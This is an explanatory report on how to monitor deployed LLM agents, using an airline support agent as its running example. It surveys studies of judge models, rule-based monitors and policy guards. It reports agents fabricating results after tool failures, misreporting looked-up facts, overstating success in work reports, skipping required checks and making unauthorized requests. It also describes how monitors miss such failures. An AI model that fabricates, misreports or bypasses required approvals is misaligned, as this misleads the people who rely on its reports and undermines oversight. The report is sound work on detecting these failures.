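Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, labelled 225 traces of agents that handle industrial equipment and found more than one type of error in 48.7% of the faulty ones. In their main example, a user asks whether a chiller's water flow showed any anomalies during a certain week. The detection tool returns nothing, and the agent answers, "Yes, anomalies were detected". A rule that looks only for error markers might miss this, so it also has to treat an empty result as a failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that the biggest factor in whether agents make up the missing value is whether the tool signals its failure. None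 of the nine agent frameworks it audited specifies what the model should do when a tool fails.

Coding agents often refer to files or software modules that don't exist. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) confirmed 9,595 calls with such invented inputs among 120,801, and 43.9% of the 4,398 runs they studied had at least one. Their detector identifies what each proposed call assumes and checks the workspace before the call runs. It had a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.817, which implies a sensitivity of about 72%, and took a median of 1.5 milliseconds. The best model judge had an F1 of 0.604, and the comparable time for a judge was 17.73 seconds. But the detector only checks whether a thing exists, so a similar check would miss an airline agent entering another passenger's real booking reference.

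An agent can also retrieve the right information and then report something else. In a case from *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a customer falsely claims to be a Gold member. The agent looks up the account, which lists the membership as "regular", but hands the case to a human colleague with a note that begins "Gold member". The benchmark's own test passed this run because it checked only whether the agent had looked up the customer and left the database unchanged.

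Unsupported plans are the hardest of the four to catch with rules, since nothing in the trace may contradict the assumption behind them. Models also catch them less often. On the agent benchmark in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 14 models caught an average of 73% of planning errors, 82% of errors in tool calls and 84% of misread results.

### Asking a model to read the whole trace

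A model judge can look for all of these errors at once. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 693 traces from seven agent frameworks. They asked 13 models whether each trace contained a hallucination and, if so, which step caused it. Annotators had marked 443 of the traces as containing one.

GPT-5 was best at detection, with an F1 of 70.2% averaged over faulty and sound traces, compared with 48.5% for guessing. Its verdicts were right 70.6% of the time, but a judge that called every trace faulty would have been right 63.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at finding the responsible step, at 41.1%. On errors in tool use, the five proprietary models averaged only 11.6%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the best of them at 19.4%, and GPT-5 scored below the 7.2% that guessing achieved.

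These scores probably understate what a judge would do on ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues wanted difficult cases, so they ran four models on the traces and threw out every trace on which all four agreed. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 did worse on longer traces, finding the responsible step in 40.3% of traces with up to five steps and in 23.9% of those with 11 or more. Showing it the trace one step at a time raised its overall score from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as much input text.

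HaluCheck, the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, appeared in November 2026 and covers newer models. Its agent portion starts from real traces. The researchers had a language model plant one error in a trace and adjust the later steps to fit, so they knew where each error began. Half of the test traces contain an error, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on the English traces, at 72.36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Chinese ones, at 64.55%. Most of the other models scored close to 50% in Chinese. A manual review of samples judged 92% of the planted errors valid in English and 84% in Chinese.

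Gemini 3.1 Pro found the first faulty step in 76% of HaluCheck's English agent traces. This figure isn't comparable with the 41.1% in AgentHallu, because HaluCheck counts only the traces that the model had already flagged correctly, and because planted errors differ from natural ones. Across the 14 models, accuracy on HaluCheck's English agent traces correlated only weakly with accuracy on AgentHallu (0.17, not statistically significant). The share of faulty traces that a model caught correlated much more strongly between the two benchmarks (0.87).

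A single overall score can hide large differences between types of error. The judge in Badave and colleagues' study caught 82% of procedural errors, such as skipping a step or falsely claiming to have finished it. It caught only 18% of references to things that appear nowhere earlier in the trace, though the sample was small (three of 17). The judge's prompt included the question, an expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but had no separate place for tool results, which may have contributed to the misses. A live judge also wouldn't have the expected answer. Ordinary code is good at finding references to missing things, since it can search the trace for a booking number or an amount.

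### A fast monitor and the test of chance

Simple rules take almost no compute to run, but they can appear to work when they don't. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) gives an example. The study ran 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, and included a monitor that makes no model calls and takes a median of 7 microseconds per trace. At that speed, it would check the airline's 50,000 daily conversations in about a third of a second.

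The monitor withholds the agent's answer if the agent runs into a second tool error or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it withheld the answer on 33.5% of 600 tasks, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

Abstaining reduces wrong answers even when the cases are picked at random, so the fair comparison is with a monitor that abstains equally often but at random. It would let through 66.5% of the tasks, and 55.8% of those answers would be wrong, or 37.1% of all tasks. So about 19 points of the 23-point improvement came from answering less often and only about 4 from choosing the right cases. The gain from choosing cases came entirely from the rule about tool errors, as 85% of its abstentions fell on tasks that the agent had otherwise got wrong. For the rule about numbers the figure was 24%, well below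 the 56% that random choice would give, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures.

The same test applies to any check that raises flags, because a check that flags enough conversations will always catch some failures. If the airline picked 648 conversations at random each day, about three would contain a failure, whereas its check finds 150 failures with the same number of flags. The precision of random flags equals the prevalence, and a check does better than chance only if its sensitivity is higher than its false positive rate.

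Even the 4 points depend on a poor scoring method. The benchmark's reference answers only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and the original scoring accepted any answer that shared a prominent word with the reference, so an invented temperature for Mumbai could count as correct. Gurram wrote a stricter validator that works out what the tools should have returned, then checks the agent's calls, their inputs, any changes they made and the values in the answer. Under this validator, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the same traces fell from 63.4% to 5.6%, because the model had usually answered without running a tool.

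Using the validator also reversed the conclusion about the monitor. Of the 186 checkable tasks on which the monitor had abstained, the agent without a monitor got 100 wrong. If the same number of tasks had been chosen at random, about 130 would have been ones it got wrong. Some of the gap may be noise, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini produced different labels about 15% of the time, but the monitor showed no ability to pick out wrong answers.

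People who can't see the tool results make the same mistake as the crude scoring. Three annotators who saw only the task descriptions agreed closely with one another, but their majority verdict differed from the validator's in 18 cases. The tool results supported the validator in 16 of those cases and the annotators in none. The airline's reviewers would need to see the full trace as well as the agent's reply.

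Gurram also measured two failures that the monitor can't detect. In one experiment, the software replaced a single input to the agent's first tool call with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester for London. The share of wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 paired runs. Where the altered call ran without errors, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The monitor's error rule fired no more often, because nothing had gone wrong technically. A panel of three model judges, comparing answers with the task descriptions, registered a rise of only 2.5 points. A check would have to compare the inputs with the passenger's request to catch such an error.

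The monitor also misses answers that report a tool result when no tool has run. Between 0% and 42.5% of traces contained such an answer, depending on the model. Those rates are a poor guide to other systems, because the tested system let a model write a tool call and a final answer together and then discarded the call. Gurram tried a simple rule that flags any answer claiming a tool result when the trace holds no tool output. Against a model judge's verdicts, the rule had 96% precision and 66% sensitivity.

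### Catching failures while the agent runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared rules with a statistical monitor that learns the pattern of healthy runs and raises an alarm when a run departs from it. In 30 agent runs with no planted errors, 11 failed: seven stopped silently without an answer, three gave invented counts and one mixed in unsupported material.

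A five-line rule that checked whether the last step was empty or a bare tool call caught all seven silent stops and flagged none of the 19 sound runs. The statistical monitors caught one of the three inventions. Even after recalibration, they raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs, and flagging runs at random at that rate would also be expected to catch about one invention in three.

With so few cases, the detection rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 59% to 100% for the seven silent stops caught out of seven, and 1% to 91% for the one invented answer caught out of three. The result for silent stops is still believable, because the rule looks for almost exactly what defines one. The result for invented answers shows only that the monitors can miss them. A follow-up study planned in advance to collect at least ten invented answers, but it got two in 55 runs and made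 no claim about detection.

Checks that recompute the answer from the record did better in larger tests. One of Dubey's rules adds up the figures that the tools returned and compares the sum with the total the agent gave. Another checks that the agent made every call the task requires. On 120 new runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the first rule caught 54% of the failures and the two together caught 93%, with no false flags on 64 sound runs. That is a strong result for a task with known steps and a sum at the end, but many support conversations have neither. With only 64 sound runs, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 5.6%, which would produce almost 2,800 false flags a day at the airline.

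Flags raised during a run can also help the agent recover. When Dubey returned 55 failed runs to an earlier step and told the agent which check it had failed, 45% succeeded, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again.

None of these methods can catch a plausible wrong value that comes from the tool itself. If the booking system returns a fare of $420 for the $240 ticket and the agent repeats it, the message matches the trace. Dubey concludes that detecting such errors requires an outside reference, which for the airline might be the payment record.

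The trace can also confirm that an agent did something without showing that it achieved what the agent claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it studied overstated success, some of them after the software had built correctly or passed its recorded tests. One agent raised a default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The default had changed, but the page's own searches still requested 100 results. The airline would face the same problem if its refund tool reported success as soon as the payment system accepted a request. The claim "Your money is back on your card" would then match the trace, but the airline could verify it only by checking the payment again a few days later.

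## Policy compliance: rules on words, actions and procedure

An agent can describe its work truthfully and still break the company's rules. If the airline's agent refunds a Basic ticket three days after booking and writes "I have refunded your $240", the claim matches the trace, but the fare rules did not allow a refund. A policy check compares what the agent did with what the rules permit.

### What a check needs to see

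Company policies mix rules on what the agent may say, rules on which actions it may take, and rules on the steps it must complete first. A check needs different evidence for each.

| Kind of rule | Example at the airline | Least that a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Don't advise passengers on visas | The agent's messages |
| Actions | Refund Basic tickets only within 24 hours of booking | The refund call, its time and the booking record |
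| Procedure | List the details of a change and get the passenger's consent before making it | Both sides' messages, the tool call that makes the change, and their order |

Procedural rules also differ in where evidence of compliance appears. If the agent must verify a passenger's identity before opening a booking, the trace records the lookup as a tool call. If it must offer travel insurance before completing a booking, the offer may appear only in the text of the conversation.

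*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorts the rules of an airline policy by the evidence needed to check them. The policy comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service conversations and a language model plays the customer. The policy contains 43 separate requirements. Code could check 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers per booking, from the inputs of a tool call alone. The other 29, or 67%, depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup.

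The 67% figure overstates how much of the policy ordinary code can't check, because code can look up a booking too. By Kang and colleagues' labels, ten of the 29 need only a lookup, such as the ban on changing the flights on a basic economy ticket. The other 19, or 44% of the 43, depend on the conversation. Code that reads the trace could still easily check a few of these, such as the rule that the agent make only one tool call at a time.

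### Turning a written policy into a check

The most direct method is to write code that inspects each tool call. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolGuard, a system that generates this code automatically. A language model reads the policy once and writes a Python function for each tool that can change a record. For example, when the agent tries to cancel a booking, the function fetches the booking, calculates how long ago the passenger made it, and blocks the call if the policy doesn't allow a cancellation. The same facts always produce the same result. However, the functions can't read the conversation, so they can't check whether the passenger agreed to the change.

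*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a system that stores messages, tool calls and results as a graph of which events may have influenced others. Its formal rules are written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, and can refer to the order and history of events as well as the latest call. One airline rule denies a booking that includes checked bags if the passenger hasn't asked for any. Kang and colleagues discuss an earlier version of FORGE under the name PCAS.

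To apply the bag rule, FORGE has to determine from the messages whether the passenger asked for bags. According to Kang and colleagues, the published airline rules for PCAS did this by searching for listed keywords. If the list contained only "bag" and "luggage", the search would miss a passenger who wrote "I'll have two suitcases". A FORGE policy writer can use a classifier instead, but the verdict is then only as reliable as the classifier.

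PolicyGuard, built by Kang and colleagues, uses a model judge. Whenever the agent tries to change something, the judge receives the proposed call, the conversation so far, the tool results, the full policy and a checklist for that tool. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it with a message naming what is missing, such as an offer of insurance. The judge is prompted to trust only facts that tool results confirm, so a passenger's claim to have booked that morning isn't enough.

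A judge can apply nearly any rule that can be put into words, but it can also misapply the rule. In one PolicyGuard run, the judge blocked a change after the customer had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", because the reply wasn't the literal answer "yes". In another, it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card held enough money to cover a fare difference. The card held too little, and the booking system rejected the payment.

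All of these methods can fail if the written policy is translated incorrectly. Kang and colleagues had GPT 5.4 write PolicyGuard's airline checklists, then compared them with the policy by hand. The checklists covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and eight partly. They missed one, the ban on changing cabin class after the passenger has flown part of the trip. They also allowed Gold members in business class three free bags instead of four. Palumbo and colleagues warn of similar errors when a model translates a policy into Datalog. If FORGE observes every relevant event, it can guarantee that no action breaks the formal rules, but not that those rules match the policy.

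### Results on simulated airline tasks

Both groups tested their systems on tau2-bench's 50 airline tasks and ran each task four times. To solve a task, the agent has to leave the database in the correct state and meet any conditions on what it tells the customer. In 24 of the tasks the customer wants something the policy forbids, and in the other 26 the agent should make a change. The table gives the share of tasks each agent solved in all four of Kang and colleagues' runs.

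| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

PolicyGuard's gains came almost entirely from refusal tasks. With PolicyGuard, every agent solved all 24 refusal tasks in all four runs. Without it, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 18, and Sonnet 4.6 solved 23. On the tasks that called for a change, GPT 5.4 stayed at five of 26 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at six, while Sonnet 4.6 rose from 13 to 15. The samples are small, and Sonnet 4.6's six-point gain amounts to three tasks, but the overall gain is statistically significant when the three agents are pooled (p = 0.003).

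ToolGuard lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by blocking too many of the agent's attempted changes. It stopped 78.5% of them, compared with 37% for PolicyGuard. The number of change tasks that Sonnet 4.6 solved in all four runs fell from 13 to 5. ToolGuard returns a fixed error message, which led agents to retry blindly. PolicyGuard's messages name the missing step, and agents could usually correct the problem in one turn.

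Kang and colleagues also tested how much the judge depends on the conversation. Using a version of PolicyGuard with the policy but no checklist, they removed the messages between agent and customer and left the tool calls and results. The agent completed none of the 104 runs of the change tasks, because the judge let no legitimate change through. With the messages restored, it completed 26%. On the refusal tasks, the judge without the messages scored slightly higher, with 99% of runs correct against 96%. A test set made up only of forbidden requests would therefore have favored the judge without the messages.

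FORGE's tests used different models, so its scores aren't directly comparable with PolicyGuard's. The average share of airline tasks solved in all four runs rose from 58% to 67% across three agents. GPT-5.2's share rose from 34% to 62% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 64% to 72%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 76% to 68%, a drop of four tasks. On 114 retail tasks, the average rose from 72% to 75%.

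The two systems differ most in speed. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE took a median of 0.72 milliseconds to authorize an action, measured from the agent's side. A PolicyGuard check that passed a call took a median of 7.9 seconds with GPT 5.4 and 19.2 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Including the extra conversation after a block, PolicyGuard added an average of 13 seconds per task for GPT 5.4 and 45 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the judge cut the median check time to 2.6 seconds, but the GPT 5.4 agent's score fell from 58% to 52%.

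### When the verdict only raises an alert

These systems improve task scores by blocking an action and letting the agent try again. In FORGE's airline tests, the whole gain came from the 33 combinations of task and model in which it blocked at least one action, where the share solved in all four runs rose by 45.5 percentage points. If the same verdict only raises an alert, the agent still breaks the rule, the improvement disappears, and a reviewer finds out later.

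If these checks flagged actions instead of blocking them, they would raise too many alerts. ToolGuard would flag more than 70% of attempted changes. PolicyGuard's judge would flag fewer, but still many. With GPT 5.4 as the agent, it blocked 109 of 247 attempted changes, and 95 of those blocks came in tasks where the customer was entitled to a change.

Some of those 95 blocks may be correct, because the judge should stop an agent that tries to change a booking before asking for consent. When PolicyGuard is used as a guard, such a block leads the agent to ask the passenger one more question, but if it were used as a check, it would flag a change that the passenger wanted but never confirmed. Kang and colleagues labelled calls by the type of task, not by whether each call broke a rule, so their results don't show what share of the flags reviewers would find correct.

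Running the judge overnight would remove the delay but not the expense. With GPT 5.4, PolicyGuard added about 1.1 cents per conversation, or roughly $560 a day for the airline's 50,000 conversations if they cost the same. PolicyGuide, a later system from the same researchers, checks the agent's progress each time the customer sends a message. Its fees were about 40 cents per conversation, which would come to $20,000 a day.

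A check can also examine more if it runs after the conversation ends. PolicyGuard runs only when the agent tries to change a record, so it doesn't check a promise of a refund if the agent never calls the refund tool. The damage in the Air Canada case came from a sentence in an answer, which a guard on actions would not have inspected. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, presents AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's prompt and evaluates finished traces against them.

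A check that runs only on actions can also miss mistakes in the steps leading up to them. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) studied this in *PolicyGuide*, using tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where an agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do and verify the result, often without changing any record itself. Two of the researchers wrote down the required steps and their order. The agent followed every applicable step in 35% of its successful runs with no guard, 24% with PolicyGuard and 63% with PolicyGuide.

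Strict order matters less for airline procedures than for telecom ones. Kang and colleagues classed 54% of the telecom requirements as ordered steps, but only 4.7% of the airline requirements. Most airline procedures are prerequisites that the agent can complete in any order before it acts, so a check can verify them when the agent books or cancels.

Some violations appear only when several actions are checked together. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the whole breaks the policy. For example, suppose the airline lets its agent issue up to a total of $100 in vouchers per passenger without approval, and the agent gives one passenger three vouchers of $80. A rule applied to each call separately passes all three. A rule applied to the finished trace can add them up. If the agent issued them in separate conversations, the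 check also needs the passenger's account history.

### Skipped steps that happen to do no harm

An agent can skip a required step and still reach the right result. Suppose a passenger writes that she booked this morning and wants to cancel, and the agent cancels without opening the booking to check the date. If she told the truth, the refund and the database record are both correct, but if the next passenger lies, the airline refunds a ticket it didn't have to.

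Rabinovich and colleagues call these cases near-misses and built a detector that finds them in finished traces. For each change the agent made, the detector replays ToolGuard's function for that tool and notes which records the function needs to look up. It then searches the earlier part of the trace for the same lookup or another that returns the same information. If it finds neither, it reports a near-miss.

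Six models were tested on a corrected version of the airline tasks. Depending on the model, between 8% and 17% of the conversations in which the agent tried to change a record contained a near-miss and still ended correctly. The lookup that agents skipped most often was the flight's status, which the policy requires before moving a passenger to a new flight. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic because some of the tasks were designed to get the agent to break a rule.

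The detector's accuracy depended on which model wrote its search code. One of the researchers labelled about 400 traces by hand, and the detector found every near-miss in them with code from either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.1 Codex. It raised no false flags with Claude Sonnet 4's code, but only 35% to 41% of its flags were right with GPT-5.1 Codex's. There were only about 28 near-misses, so the true sensitivity could be below 90%. Rabinovich and colleagues also used the same traces to choose the better version. Still, a company can read the search code and correct it before using it, which it can't do with a judge's reasoning.

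The method shows whether the agent obtained the necessary information, but not whether the agent understood it. It also doesn't cover rules about consent, because asking for consent isn't a lookup. If ToolGuard's function omits a condition, the detector won't check for the corresponding step.

A reviewer who knows that the airline requires the lookup would count a near-miss as a failure, even though nobody lost money. An airline that checked only outcomes would not learn about the agent's habit of skipping the lookup until someone exploited it.

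### Facts that appear nowhere in the trace

Every method so far assumes that the trace contains the deciding fact or that the check can retrieve it from a known source. Suppose the airline bars vouchers for accounts under fraud investigation, but only the fraud team's system records the investigations. When a passenger under investigation asks for a voucher, the agent finds an ordinary account and issues one. A judge that reads the whole conversation and the policy will also miss the violation.

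Wu and Gong (2026) name this problem in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* and introduce a benchmark for it, PhantomPolicy. In their opening example, a user asks an office assistant to share everything in the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with harmless names. One of them, the "Team Reference Sheet", is a headcount-planning document that only HR and management may see, but the assistant can't tell this from the file's name or the tool's response.

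PhantomPolicy has 120 cases about email and file sharing. In 60, the requested action breaks a hidden rule, and in the other 60 a similar action is allowed. The violations fall into eight categories, including messages to people who have left a company and summaries that mix internal figures into a document for a partner. Wu and Gong ran five models on every case and reviewed all 600 traces by hand. They changed 32 labels because agents didn't always do what the designers had expected.

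The models broke the hidden rule in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The system prompt probably raised these numbers, since it instructed the agent to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. But a more cautious prompt wouldn't have identified the restricted file.

Adding the general rules to the prompt, still without the facts about particular files and people, cut the violation rate from 95% to 41% across the five models. With the rules added, rates ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. Some of the improvement presumably came from general caution, because the models still didn't know which files the rules covered. Wu and Gong counted only violations in the allowed cases, so the results don't show how much legitimate work the models declined.

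They then compared two checks on the finished traces from the original prompt. The first searched outgoing content and visible files for patterns such as sums of money and words like "salary". Its precision was 96%, but its sensitivity was only 40%. The filter was deliberately simple, and commercial products use more information, but a check that reads only the text can't find a restriction the text doesn't mention.

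The second check, Sentinel, had access to a database of the organization's people, documents, projects and groups, with labels for who may see what. For each outgoing action, Sentinel made a temporary copy of this database, added the proposed flow of information and tested the result against seven rules. It caught 267 of 304 violations, or 88%, and wrongly flagged five of 295 traces without violations. In ten of the cases it missed, Sentinel had recommended asking the user for clarification, which Wu and Gong didn't count as a detection. Flagging those cases too would raise the detection rate to 91%, but might also produce more false flags.

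Sentinel's precision was 98%, but half of the traces in the test were violations. At the airline's failure rate of 0.5%, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give a precision of about 21%. Wu and Gong also wrote the cases, the database and the rules, so the database held every fact the rules needed, without the gaps a real company's records would have.

They measured the effect of such gaps in a separate test that began with every violation detected. Removing a random tenth of the people and documents from the database lowered sensitivity to an average of 87%, and removing half lowered it to 52%. The kind of information missing also mattered, since erasing the labels that separate internal from external people and documents lowered sensitivity to 40%. For the airline, connecting the check to the fraud team's records would therefore do more good than buying a better judge. But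 it would also create a second place where sensitive records could leak, so the airline might pass the check only a yes or no for each account.

### How much to leave to code

Palumbo and colleagues argue for enforcing policy outside the model, because instructions in a prompt do not guarantee compliance. In one test, they applied FORGE, their enforcement tool, to a drug-safety system whose agents needed a supervisor's approval before requesting label data from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without FORGE, the agents ignored this requirement in all 15 trials and made 40 unauthorized requests. With FORGE, no unauthorized request went through, and the system still answered correctly in every trial.

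Kang and colleagues reply that much of a company's policy concerns the conversation, which code is poorly suited to checking. Their test without the messages supports this, since a tool call that books a flight looks the same whether or not the passenger agreed to it.

The approval rule in the drug-safety test was also procedural, though, and code enforced it perfectly because the agents requested approval through a tool, which left a record in a fixed format. The airline could do the same for consent by showing the passenger a summary of the change with a button to confirm it. The trace would record the click, and a rule could require one before every change. A tool that sends a standard insurance offer and records the answer would let code check that rule too. These changes would let code check rules that otherwise need the judge, but they would make the conversation more rigid.

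Some rules would still need a judge. Code can confirm that the passenger clicked the button, but it can't easily determine whether the agent had just described the change misleadingly, or whether a story about a sick relative meets the insurance terms. A list of banned phrases would also miss much visa advice.

PolicyGuard's errors suggest a similar division. The judge wrongly passed two calls in the refusal tasks, one because of the gift-card balance and one because it believed a nonexistent flight was available. A lookup would have prevented both errors. The airline could therefore use code for anything it can check against its records, which by Kang and colleagues' labels covers 24 of the 43 requirements, and use the judge only for the conversation. Code would also give the same verdict on the same input every night, so a jump in flags would reflect a change in the agent, the traffic or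 the rules, and not a judge's inconsistency.

Because code applies rules consistently, an error in a rule affects every case the rule covers. If the airline's code allowed Gold members in business class three free bags instead of four, it would flag every such member who correctly got a fourth. These false flags would fill the review queue on the first day, and someone would fix the rule. A missing rule, like the one on cabin changes, is harder to notice because it raises no flags. The airline would discover the gap only by reading conversations that its checks had passed.

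## Sentiment: the agent's tone and its users' reactions

When a wrong answer passes an airline's automated checks, some passengers object to it. Their objections can expose failures that nobody thought to write a rule against. They are less useful when a failure benefits the passenger, because someone who gets a cabin change that policy forbids has no reason to complain.

Sentiment analysis classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. It needs no fare rules or booking records, so a company can start using it on the first day. The meaning of the scores depends on whose text the software reads and what the company takes the result to show.

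### Tone, satisfaction and correctness

People use "sentiment" loosely for the tone of the agent's message, the tone of the user's reply and the user's satisfaction, and they sometimes treat all three as evidence that the output was correct. Any one of these four, including correctness, can be good while another is bad.

| Pair | Case at the airline |
|---|---|
| Agent's tone and user's tone | The agent apologizes politely for the third time, and the passenger swears at it |
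| Agent's tone and satisfaction | The agent writes only "Refunded: $240", and the passenger is delighted |
| Agent's tone and correctness | The agent warmly explains that the baggage allowance is 23 kg, when it is now 20 kg |
| User's tone and satisfaction | The passenger writes "OK, thanks", gives up on the agent and phones the airline |
| User's tone and correctness | The agent rightly refuses to refund a three-day-old Basic ticket, and the passenger calls it a scam |
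| Satisfaction and correctness | The agent promises a refund on that ticket, and the passenger is happy until the money doesn't arrive |

Software can estimate the agent's and the user's tone from the text. An airline still has to ask passengers whether they are satisfied, or guess, and it needs the fare rules, the booking and the trace to check whether the agent's output was right. Air Canada, for example, noticed its chatbot's false answer only when the passenger complained almost three months later.

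Satisfaction and correctness also differ in larger samples. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) asked users of the coding agent OpenHands to rate its work from one to five stars, and compared versions built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 did better on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching kinds of task. The biggest reversal was in writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 led by 19% on the benchmark and trailed by 17.9% in ratings. The results suggest that a company can't substitute ratings for tests of correctness. They don't prove that users liked faulty code, because some of the comparisons rest on only a few dozen ratings and the users' tasks differed from the benchmarks'.

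### Scoring each message as a reaction

A message such as "No, I meant the return flight" gives the agent a new instruction and also shows that it misunderstood the last request. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) presents a scoring method based on this double role, which treats each user message as a reaction to the output just before it.

The method skips the first message in a conversation because the agent hasn't done anything yet. This matters for an airline, where many passengers arrive angry about a delay. A language model sorts each later message into one of five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive. If the result is negative, a second prompt separates what the person wrote from any pasted error messages, and the model scores only the person's words. Nam and colleagues added this step because their users were software developers, who often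 paste in error logs that read as negative. Similarly, an airline passenger might paste in a cancellation notice that begins "We regret to inform you".

Finally, the method converts the categories to numbers between −1 and 1 and averages them over the conversation. Suppose a passenger corrects the agent (−0.5), asks a neutral question (0) and then thanks it (0.5). The average is 0, the same as for a passenger who showed no reaction. Averages are useful for comparing weeks or versions of an agent, but an airline that wants to find bad answers would do better to use the lowest score in each conversation.

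Scoring the user's words separately from the agent's reduces false alarms about user frustration. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, tested several detectors on 555 real conversations with an automated appointment-booking system. A standard sentiment model that read whole conversations flagged 92% of the frustrated users, but also 89% of the others, partly because it counted the system's frequent apologies as negative. When the model read only the user's last message, it flagged 58% of the frustrated users and 28% of the others.

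The booking company's own check searched for insults, profanity and other negative words. Every flag it raised was correct, but it found only 1% of the frustrated users. Most people whose booking was going badly stayed polite or repeated themselves.

GPT-4o did much better when it had the whole conversation and a description of what frustration looks like in such a system. It found 96% of the frustrated users and wrongly flagged 17% of the rest. This would still be too many flags for the airline, since the check would flag about 8,500 of the day's 50,000 conversations even if no passenger were frustrated. The booking conversations came from stages where frustration was common, and about a third of the users in the sample were frustrated.

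### Results from 372 developers

Nam and colleagues applied their method to nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's own developers use. The sample covered 372 developers, about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 user turns. About 7% of the turns were negative and 1% were positive. Developers clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on only 0.6% of turns, so the method produced more than 13 times as many signals as the buttons. The method couldn't score conversations in which the developer wrote only one message, which made up a third of the total.

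To test the scores, two of the researchers hand-labelled a sample of 50 turns from each category. The software agreed with their labels on 75% of turns overall and 85% of the negative ones. That is accurate enough for a review queue to contain mostly real complaints.

The 75% agreement on neutral turns is less reassuring. The researchers appear to have sampled turns by the software's own label. If so, the software missed a reaction in a quarter of the turns it scored as neutral. That would be about 6,750 turns, more than twice the roughly 2,900 it scored as positive or negative.

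Nam and colleagues also tested whether unhappy developers stopped using the assistant. They averaged each developer's sentiment scores over four weeks and checked whether the developer returned at all in the next four. The correlation was in the expected direction but weak, at 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned. The airline couldn't use such a score to predict which passengers it would lose.

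### Labels from onlookers and from users

The two people who labelled the Google messages inferred each developer's satisfaction from the conversation, using clues such as an apology in the assistant's next reply. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, instead used the users' own marks of which ChatGPT responses left them dissatisfied. The English data has 107 conversations with 824 user messages, 17.8% of which came right after a marked response.

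Saito and colleagues tested whether software could pick out those messages. They ranked the messages from most to least suspicious and measured average precision, which is the precision averaged across all levels of sensitivity. A random ranking would score 17.8% on average, the share of dissatisfied messages. The best method, a small language model trained for the task, scored about 33%. GPT-5.1, prompted without further training, scored about 26%.

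The same small model scored 32% when it read only ChatGPT's response, so adding the user's reaction barely improved its score. All of these figures are rough, since each test set contained only about 44 dissatisfied messages, and the 32% varied by about seven points between splits of the data.

The Google result looks better partly because the studies used different measures, but the source of the labels also matters. An onlooker can label only the feelings that appear in the text, and the software reads the same text. Agreement between them therefore shows only that the software matched the onlooker's impression, which may differ from what the user felt. An onlooker would label a user neutral if the user was disappointed but didn't write about the disappointment, even though the user would report being dissatisfied.

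The star ratings in Chen and colleagues' study also came from the users themselves and were just as hard to predict. Predictions from the best model they trained had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings, even though the model had information about the agent's work as well as the user's messages. Three model judges that read the full record had correlations between 0.14 and 0.23 and tended to predict lower ratings than users gave. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, and those who did tended to write more messages, so their ratings may not represent all users.

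Onlookers don't always agree with one another either. In the booking study, three in-house experts labelled the same conversations as frustrated or not. Their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An airline that wants to find visibly upset passengers can train and test its sentiment check on labels from outside observers. To find out how many passengers were dissatisfied, it has to ask them, preferably by surveying the passengers from a random sample of conversations.

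### What users do when they are dissatisfied

Users also react by repeating a question, rewording it, asking for a person or leaving. Saito and colleagues give the example of someone who asked ChatGPT for a shop's Instagram bio and replied to the draft with only "SHORTER". The word means little alone, but it stands out next to the longer request before it. The average precision of one of their methods, which flags messages that differ from the usual pattern, rose from 20.0% to 32.8% when it was also given the user's previous message.

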